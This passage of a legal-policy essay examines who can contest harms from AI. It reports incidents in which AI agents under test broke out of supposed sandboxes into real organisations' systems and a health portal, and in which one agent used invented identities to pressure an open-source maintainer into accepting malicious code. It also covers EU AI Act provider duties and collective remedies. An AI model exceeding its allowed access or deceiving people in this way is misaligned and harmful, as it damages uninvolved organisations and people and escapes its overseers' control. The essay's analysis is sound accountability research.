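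OpenAI has an interest in this answer, and the government was still investigating when Marles gave his answer. Statistics can also identify a person, for example when only one patient in a small town had a rare operation. But nobody has suggested that the agent found a table of statistics like that, and on the present evidence no patient has a right to a notice or anything else.

If the agent had opened patient records, Australia's Privacy Act would have required the agency to notify the patients and the privacy regulator if the unauthorised access was likely to cause the patients serious harm. Patients could also have asked the agency for the information it held about them. A patient could have used the notice to watch for fraud or blackmail, but she would still have had nothing to review, because the agent was collecting spending figures and had not decided anything about her treatment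 or benefits.

The notice would also have come late, because an agency cannot warn people about a breach it has not noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

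### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were connected to the internet.

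The models did not select the organisations because of anything those organisations had done. One had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Another ran an application that a model found after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. The third was a security company whose scanner automatically ran code that a model had published. Picking one target out of 9,000 had no decision subject because the choice concerned a company's software, although it was a choice between alternatives and had serious effects outside the test.

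Some of the data may be about people, though. In the most serious case, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows from a working system. Anthropic does not say whether the rows were about customers, employees or machine parts. It also withholds the organisations' names to protect them, which is understandable. But customers can exercise their right of access only against an organisation they can name, so any who were affected depend on that organisation to warn them.

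Like their customers, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had been unaware of the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. The published code had also run on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic says it notified the security company and the registry that distributed the code, but does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

By then the organisations needed help with repairs, and perhaps compensation. Human review would have been useful earlier, if an employee had been reading the logs while the tests ran. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner. But the company takes this kind of precaution for its own reasons, and the organisations could not have requested it because they did not know about the tests.

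### The maintainer who received the messages

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve its code. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' attempts from 25 to 28 July failed and caused no known harm.

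The maintainer has the strongest claim to attention in the four cases, as an identifiable person whom an agent had tried to deceive. But the maintainer made the only decision about the code. The agent was trying to influence that decision, like the chatbot that talks someone out of a good pension plan, and Article 22 does not cover such influence.

A lawyer could reply that the agent must have assessed the maintainer to choose its arguments, perhaps concluding that this person would give in to several impatient users. Such an assessment would concern an individual, but its effect was a few dishonest messages, which is far less serious than a refused loan. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the harm would have been greater, but it would have fallen mostly on the people who installed the software, whom the agent had not assessed.

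The maintainer could see the messages but could not tell from them that they came from a government test, because the identities were false. The institute published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. Since the test had ended, a reviewer could not withdraw the pressure or change the outcome, which was already in the maintainer's favour.

Under UK data protection law, the maintainer can still ask the institute for a copy of the personal data that its agents collected or generated, unless an exemption such as national security applies. The copy might reveal which accounts were fake, which would help the project remove them. If the institute refused, the maintainer could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office.

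### How long it took

The organisations that ran the agents took between nine days and about three months to tell outsiders what had happened. The delays below run from the first known action to the first notice.

| Incident | First known action | First notice | Delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, OpenAI to Hugging Face | 9 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
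| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, OpenAI to Services Australia | 83 days | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 27 July, Anthropic to the organisations it could reach | At least 88 days for the earliest | 30 July |
| British test | 25 July | 4 August, public statement | 10 days | 4 August |

The British figure is an upper limit, because the institute may have written to the maintainer before publishing its statement. In the Australian case, 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI recorded the incident. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents could have shortened those 29 days, but not the 54 days before them.

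Much of the information about these incidents came to light because one organisation's disclosure prompted another to look. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in the British test began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, after Anthropic had found its own incidents but before it published them.

### Who acted

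Hugging Face responded to the break-in first. By 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, it had closed the flaws they used and removed their access. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. The AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Out-Law News quotes the institute calling its own failure "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action".

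OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted them to the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it read date from 7 July or later.

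METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that it knew its report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting. It stands by its conclusions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned repairs.

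OpenAI reported that on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. People who could have intervened had looked at the activity and let it continue, and they had far more information than any outsider who might have asked for a review.

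Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the UK's data protection regulator made enquiries with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, supported a forensic investigation. Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Information Age, the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

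Parliament obtained much of the detail about the delays. On 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. In some of them, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A patient who asked Services Australia for her own data would not have received any of these messages.

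## Duties on model providers that need no complainant

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their tests without waiting for outsiders to complain, but they decided for themselves when to stop and whom to tell. Legislators can instead require precautions through ex ante oversight, which consists of duties and checks that apply before harm occurs and without a complaint. Shavell recommended combining such rules with liability, partly because those who cause harm cannot always pay for it.

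For general-purpose models, the AI Act gives the provider and the European Commission the work that fell mostly to the refused loan applicant.

| Task | Refused loan | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | The applicant asks the bank to reconsider | The provider must assess the model, and the Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative |
| Finding the facts | She asks which data the bank used and sends a receipt | The provider tests the model and reports the results, and the Commission can demand documents or run its own tests |
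| Obtaining a change | A loan officer approves the loan | The provider adds safeguards or holds the model back, and the Commission can order restrictions |

Duties that need no complainant can protect people who don't know they are in danger. But under them, regulators lack information that only the applicant has. For example, no official in Brussels will discover that a particular bank customer cleared a debt last year.

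### Which models fall under the rules

*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which applies however the provider puts the model on the market. Where the provider is based and whether it charges for the model also make no difference.

Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from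 the scientific panel.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the strict rules to apply to a model. They read Article 51 together with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also requires a significant impact on the EU market and a risk that can spread through products built on the model. If capabilities were enough, they argue, the rules would cover even a model whose safeguards prevented it from posing any wide danger.

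The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company whose agents broke out of a test could therefore argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. The duty to notify the AI Office during training suggests that the Act can apply before release. So does the code of practice for these models, under which providers are to assess risk when they decide whether to develop a model further. No court has ruled on the point.

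### What every provider must do

Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document how it built and tested the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The duty to inform other companies could help people who have a review right. An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot has to explain the ranking but cannot see how the model works. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points to a general clause that requires the provider to give the next company in the chain whatever it needs to comply with the Act. According to the paper, this arguably includes information about bias. The paper also finds the required disclosures too thin for close supervision of an agent, so an employer probably won't get an explanation of one applicant's ranking.

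The training summary has a similar use. A novelist can check it to find out whether a company may have trained on her books, and then rely on copyright law. The duty to provide the summary does not depend on a complaint, but it makes complaining easier.

Providers that release a model openly have lighter documentation duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that a developer has little influence over a model that anyone can download and run. He considers it unclear how open a release must be to qualify. It is also unclear when a company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new one. If a software firm trains a downloaded model on a benefits office's old files and counts as a provider, it should have to document only its own changes and can rely on the original developer's documentation for the rest.

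### From finding a risk to accepting it

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nine months of drafting with more than a thousand participants. The code is voluntary, but the Act presumes that providers who follow it comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 providers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign and still has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

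The hospital administrator's chatbot, which wrote code for breaking into patient records, can illustrate the procedure. Its provider first writes a framework describing how it will handle risks, then sends the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

Every provider with a systemic-risk model must then examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The administrator's concern falls under cyberattacks, so the provider cannot leave it out.

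For the analysis, which comes next, the code of practice requires tests that show what the model can do when it has tools and works through a long task, so asking the chatbot for some code is not enough. The provider also models possible attacks, estimates the harm, involves independent evaluators and collects incident reports and user feedback. The administrator's email to the developer could therefore become part of the evidence, but this gives her no right to a reply.

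The provider must decide whether the risk is acceptable. It sets tiers based on the model's capabilities and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Suppose an attack on a hospital network takes 20 steps, and the provider has decided not to release a model that can complete more than 12 of them alone. The model completes 8 in the tests. If the provider adds a margin of 5 steps for better tools and undiscovered abilities, the total is 13, which exceeds the limit, so the risk is unacceptable.

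In that case, the company has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and reassess the risk. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit who can use it or release it in stages. The company should give the AI Office a report on the tests and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, though a provider acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late.

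After release, the provider must report serious incidents, investigate them and suggest what the authorities should do. The duty to report depends on a causal link between the model and the harm. That link is easier to establish for a break-in than for the 10,000 late diagnoses in the earlier example, where it appears only in the statistics and no doctor could report a particular case. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the competent authority must take measures after a serious incident with a high-risk system, but the Commission can choose whether to act after one with a model.

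### The Commission's powers and first steps

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

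These fines could change the calculation of the invented AI company that rejected a $100 million precaution because it would save the company only $10 million. If the company has a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million. The company saves $90 million by skipping the precaution, so it should take the precaution if

*q* × $900 million > $90 million,

where *q* is the probability that the Commission discovers the breach and imposes the maximum fine. Any probability above 10% is enough, even if no disaster ever happens. Liability alone would have worked only if the company had more than $200 billion to lose.

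The fine is much less effective against a small developer. A start-up with a turnover of $200 million would face a maximum fine of about $15 million (treating euros and dollars as equal), so it would save money by skipping the precaution even if it were certain to be fined. The Commission would have to restrict the start-up's model instead. The calculation also assumes that the law clearly requires the precaution.

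The only formal step against model providers that seems to be public so far is a round of information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules, gives 24 August.

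Some of the Commission's requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

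Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if it answers falsely. It is unclear whether the title means the same for requests about models. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly informally, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office also reported on its enforcement work that month to the Act's Advisory Forum.

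The Commission has also applied the Digital Services Act to AI on large platforms. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X under that act after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On 2 December, it asked Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make fake nude images. The AI Act's ban on such apps took effect that day, but these requests also relied on the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

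California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act similarly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, whether or not anyone has complained. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues observe that these laws base their strictest duties on characteristics of the developer as well as the model. A company therefore cannot avoid the duties by arguing about one model's risk category, but a small company with a very capable agent may escape them.

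### Harms that do not count as systemic

Hacker and colleagues criticize the code of practice for omitting fundamental rights from its four specified risks. Separately, they criticize the Act for defining systemic risk in a way that ties it to the most advanced models.

The drafters of the code chose to leave out large-scale discrimination, which Marino and colleagues report was listed as a systemic risk in the first draft. Providers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they can conclude that discrimination doesn't qualify, whereas they must always examine cyberattacks. The code does mention hallucination as a tendency that can create risk, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that the code does not name it.

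The Commission has partly answered this criticism. Help Net Security reports that the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks when it described what providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office can narrow the gap without a change in the law if it insists that providers address these threats when it reads their reports.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is harder to repair. It covers risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If this meant only the kinds of risk that older models lack, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to include any risk from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, but they conclude that the law better supports a middle reading, in which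 a risk qualifies if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

The Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. Suppose an older model gives criminals a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people, and the newest model raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 1, so the added risk is specific to the newest model. Now suppose either model would wrongly reject 50,000 women a year if employers used it to rank applicants. This harm is far more likely, but the newest model does not increase it, so it would not count as systemic.

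False answers may raise the same difficulty. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are old, but if the trend holds, false answers are becoming less specific to the most advanced models. If an older chatbot would have misled just as many patients, the 10,000 late diagnoses would fall outside the definition, even though the harm to patients would be the same.

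Hacker and colleagues partly answer this themselves. They argue that advanced models reach more people and that users may trust these models' mistakes more because the mistakes sound convincing. They think this is enough to bring large-scale discrimination under the definition, although the evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size is mixed. They see only a narrow argument for including hallucination.

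One concern is that a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even if people use it as before. The fixed threshold for training operations reduces this risk, since a new competitor does not change how a company trained its old model. But the threshold may cover models that few people use and miss a smaller one that many hospitals depend on. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises legislators to regulate uses and effects and to rely sparingly on technical proxies, and the threshold is such a proxy. However, rules that apply in advance need some test of this kind, because a provider can count training operations before release, while nobody can count the affected hospitals until they have bought the product. The Commission can correct for the threshold's omissions by designating models for their impact.

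Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit the duties of Article 55 to some models, for example to spare small companies. They want the Act to present this limit as a policy choice, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm. The change would mainly affect the largest providers, which could no longer exclude discrimination from their Article 55 duties just because older models discriminate too. It would not bring small models under the article.

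### Models that change once they can act

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates models and systems as fixed objects, whereas an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A report on its performance at Anthropic would not have predicted its performance at the newspaper.

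The code of practice partly answers this objection. It requires providers to test a model as part of an agent with tools, and it lists adaptive learning and collusion between AI systems among the sources of risk. But a provider can test only a sample of the situations in which its customers will use the model. In Omar's case, the AI company could have tested its model thoroughly and still not known that a travel company would let the model cancel tickets without asking.

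The travel company has few duties under the Act because holiday planning is not on the list of high-risk uses. The companies that make an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories too. Even for high-risk systems, the provider must design ways for people to oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the deployer to use all of them. The Act also expects someone to be able to stop a high-risk system safely, but stopping an agent may not reverse what it has already done, such as giving up the last seat on a plane.

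This is mostly a design defect, though guidance can reduce it. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other materials showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the guidelines do not change, the provider of a general chatbot that recruiters use could have to meet the high-risk requirements itself, so it would matter less whether one recruiter had changed the chatbot's purpose.

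Gardhouse and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the model to the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and to the contract, tort and financial laws that already govern them. One example would be a rule that airlines must tell passengers about cancellations, which would work whoever built the agent.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

No authority has to approve a general-purpose model before release. The code requires "appropriate" measures in line with the state of the art, which the provider chooses and justifies. Its list of possible safeguards for agents, such as ways of identifying them, is optional. Gardhouse and colleagues think that this discretion leads companies to interpret the rules differently and makes enforcement harder. The discretion also weakens the incentive from fines, because a company that skipped a $100 million precaution could argue that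 another measure was appropriate.

There are concerns that leading American providers had privileged access at the end of the drafting and too much influence on the text. But some flexibility is reasonable, since a precise rule about testing could be out of date within months. The AI Office could develop firmer expectations over time by comparing providers' reports.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski sees this partly as a question of who makes political choices. In 2021, she and Urban argued for a right to contest automated decisions. Her *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) examines what legislators gain and lose when they treat AI harms as risks to manage. One drawback is that they can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. In the hospital example, the limit of 12 attack steps looks like an engineering standard, but it also determines how much danger patients face, and the patients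 have no say in it.

Kaminski also finds that risk regulation handles measurable problems best and struggles with harms that are hard to quantify. A provider can count the steps in a cyberattack more easily than it can measure a loss of dignity. This difficulty, along with the drafters' disagreement about whether to concentrate on extreme risks, may help explain why fundamental rights lost their place in the code.

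Kaminski also objects that regulators usually try to repair a technology so that people can use it, without asking whether people should use it. Kaminski was writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, and the objection is somewhat weaker now because the code calls for providers to hold back models with unacceptable risks and the Act bans some systems.

Her point about redress still applies. Risk regulation typically does not compensate injured people, and it lacks the feedback of tort law, where companies learn what went wrong when victims sue. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act contains no private right of action. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says that people can enforce the new ban on fake nude images directly in court. But a patient misled by a chatbot would have to rely on other law, and even if the Commission fined the provider, she would still have to prove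 her own case to get compensation.

Kaminski herself gives good reasons for regulating risk. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she writes that AI harms tend to occur at scale, that causation is hard to prove and that the harms may not have happened yet, all of which makes lawsuits difficult. She suggests measures that would add to risk regulation rather than abolish it, including liability, compulsory design features and conditional licensing, under which a company could operate only while it met certain conditions.

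These are design defects that a larger regulator would not remove. The code resembles a company's internal risk management, which Kaminski distinguishes from models with more democratic oversight, such as America's National Environmental Policy Act. Legislators could require providers to publish their proposed limits and invite comments before release. Providers would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but could still disclose how much risk they would accept.

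### The people who have to check

Even well-designed duties depend on someone reading the reports. Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's staff at 125 in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but those staff were spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than supervise it. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act as a whole.

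Pay makes recruitment difficult. These are the base salaries they compare for technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000 |

Slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have also delayed appointments. The AI Office needs computing power as well as staff to test frontier models, and the Act gives no clear guidance on where that computing power should come from. The British institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

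Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR employs 30 people to evaluate a single group of risks, which makes the AI Office look small for everything it has to supervise. But the Office does not have to repeat every test, because providers and independent evaluators do much of the testing. Three outside researchers learned a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face in six days because OpenAI gave them access. The AI Office has the legal power to demand information, so a small team could investigate a serious incident if it knew what to ask for.

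This is an enforcement problem, and the Commission could ease it by raising pay, hiring faster and getting its own secure computers. It could also publish more about the requests it sends to developers. At present, the hospital administrator cannot tell whether the AI Office has asked her chatbot's developer about hacking, or whether it has read the answer.

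## Collective complaints, public-interest standing and the case for keeping review rights

The AI Act leaves enforcement of provider duties to the Commission, so the hospital administrator can report a danger but cannot make anyone act on it. To go to court, she would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts usually grant it only to people who can show that they have been, or are about to be, personally affected. Several proposals would instead let groups, organisations or the general public contest an AI system, and Dutch organisations have already won one case of this kind. Each proposal would remove only some of the obstacles to review.

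### Suing over a whole system: SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for welfare fraud. Public bodies, including the tax authority and municipalities, agreed on a risk model and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with the model. It then restored the names of people whose records looked suspicious and passed those records to the welfare ministry. The ministry examined them further and sent the participating bodies a risk notification for anyone it thought worth investigating.

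*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the government kept the model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from the court. The government published only a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year. A benefits claimant could hardly ask for a review, because the law did not require anyone to tell her that SyRI had processed her data or flagged her.

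Six organisations sued the state, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, a council that represents benefits claimants, and the trade union FNV. Two well-known writers joined them, but the court ruled the writers' claims inadmissible on procedural grounds. The case went ahead with no claimant who had personally been flagged.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because nobody could check how the system worked and it allowed 17 broad categories of data. The court also saw a risk of biased links based on poverty or an immigration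 background, and noted that the state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

The organisations had also argued that a risk notification was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court agreed that a notification significantly affects the person, but it did not rule on the rest of the definition because it could decide the case under Article 8. This helped the organisations, because under Article 22 they would have had to establish whether the ministry's staff really examined each case, and the state refused to describe the procedure.

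The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, both criticised the plans for SyRI in 2014. The government largely ignored their criticism, and parliament passed the legislation without debate. The court stopped SyRI, but only after people had lived under the system for years.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the judgment's immediate effects limited because the judgment is tied to the circumstances of this system. It also concerned the legislation rather than individual files, so a claimant whose benefits had been stopped after a notification would still have had to bring her own case. The European Convention binds states, and there was a Dutch statute to challenge. If a private insurer had run the same software, or an AI company had released a dangerous model, the organisations would have had to rely on a different law.

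### Rights that need no victim

Smuha would make such cases easier by borrowing from environmental law. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives people the right to request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, to comment on planned projects that affect the environment, and to go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. They don't have to prove that they were individually harmed.

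For AI, Smuha proposes a right to information about systems that public authorities use, including those they buy from private companies. Members of the public could also comment before an authority buys or introduces a system that may affect society, and the authority would have to justify its decision. Anyone could challenge a public decision made without public participation or a proper impact assessment. With these rights, the Dutch organisations could have demanded information about the risk model in 2014, and they might have won simply because the state had not assessed the separate SyRI projects.

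The rights Smuha proposes require neither an identified victim nor proof of what caused the harm, but they apply only to public decisions. A bank that buys credit software makes a private decision, as does a company that releases a frontier model. Smuha says only that legislators should explore extending the rights to private settings that significantly affect society, such as social media platforms, while respecting business secrets. The Aarhus Convention offers some support for going further, since it also covers unlawful acts by private persons, although it lets countries set criteria for who may sue.

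The proposal would matter more for frontier AI if a government required official approval before release, because the hospital administrator could then challenge the approval without showing that the model threatened her in particular.

Smuha also wants a public body that monitors the effects of AI on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. Such a body could look for harms like the late diagnoses. She admits that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She presents all these measures as additions to individual remedies.

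### A right for groups

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) ask how groups could jointly use rights that individuals already have. Many laws only encourage companies to consult the people a system affects. Kaminski and Malgieri want these people treated as rights holders, with a group right to contest AI systems.

One version of the group right would let a single representative challenge reopen the decisions about a whole group. Suppose the bank's software counted the loan applicant's repaid debt as unpaid because it never imports repayments from a certain lender. Article 22 requires the bank to correct only her file, but the group right would require it to recheck everyone it refused for the same reason, including people who never complained.

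Another version depends on how many people object. If objections passed a set level, the company would have to reassess the risks, redesign the system and notify the regulator. If they reached a particularly high level, the regulator could recall the system. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that a system may be unacceptable even if few people object to it. A hypothetical example of two banks shows why the choice of trigger matters.

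| | Bank that explains how to object | Bank that hides the option |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Objections | 500 | 40 |
| Refusals overturned | 10 | 30 |
| Share of objections that succeed | 2% | 75% |

A trigger set at 100 objections would apply only to the first bank, which has the better system and treats people more fairly. The share of successful objections is a better signal, but a bank that reviews its own refusals could keep that share low by rejecting every objection, so an outside body would have to check a sample of the rejected ones.

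Kaminski and Malgieri suggest basing the group right on harm to a neighbourhood or community, so it could also help people about whom the company holds no data. Customers of the closed pharmacy branches might qualify if they learned why the branches had closed. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* found that none of the laws it examined adequately provides the transparency and expertise that affected groups need to take part.

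A model that nobody has used yet has no outputs for a group to contest. *Position* (2025) proposes a "Right to AI" that could apply before a model is released, giving citizens a say in a system's objectives and the data behind it. This is a right to take part in decisions, and it would not necessarily let a dissatisfied citizen overturn them.

### Representative actions in the European Union

European organisations can already use some collective remedies. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Member states may also let such organisations act without authorisation, though not to claim compensation. In 2022, the Court of Justice confirmed in a German consumer group's case against Meta that the organisation need not identify an affected person beforehand, as long as the data processing could affect the rights of identifiable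 people.

Under the EU's directive on representative actions, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to prohibit a practice without naming a consumer or proving a loss. Compensation is harder to obtain. Each member state decides whether consumers must join the claim or are included unless they opt out, but consumers living in other countries must always join. A large claim across Europe therefore requires many people to sign up individually, which collective actions are meant to avoid.

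These rules give people who are refused a loan much of what they lack, because a consumer organisation can find many similar refusals and pay for a lawyer. They help rejected job applicants less, since the directive covers only people acting as consumers.

The AI Act is on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce, so they may be able to sue model providers. The Commission's complaint tool does not accept reports from the public that a developer has neglected systemic risk. A consumer organisation could instead argue in court that the same failure may harm consumers, which is all the directive requires. The developer would reply that only the Commission can supervise these models under the Act, and that a patient endangered by a hacker using the model is not endangered as the developer's customer. No court seems to have decided the point.

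### Class actions in the United States

The usual American remedy for small losses is a class action, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) examines how well it suits harms from AI. A dispute about an algorithm may need expensive experts, and a $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate, but not if it costs $200,000. If 50 people with such claims share a $200,000 investigation, each pays $4,000.

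Automation can make it easier to form a class. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action for sex discrimination partly because many managers had made the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. If one program had made them all, the claimants could have tested it for bias and argued that it had affected them all in the same way.

Tenants have made this kind of argument against landlords who used RealPage's pricing software. The landlords reply that the software only recommended rents and that each landlord decided whether to follow it. Since the SCHUFA ruling, European courts have faced a similar question when they determine how strongly a lender relied on a score.

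Chatbots can have the opposite effect. A static web page misleads every reader in the same way, but chatbot conversations differ, and even the same question can produce different answers, so the patients who relied on the health chatbot would have trouble showing that they all received the same bad advice. American courts also enforce contract terms that require private arbitration and prohibit class actions, and a chatbot company can put such terms in its user agreement. Omar never accepted the travel company's terms, so he might be in a better position than its customers.

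*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* suggests two legal changes that would make class actions easier. Legislators could make developers liable for how they trained or designed the system, since that conduct is the same for everyone. They could also impose liability for using a prohibited tool, whatever the outcome for a particular person. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant brought a claim of this type against a pharmacy chain.

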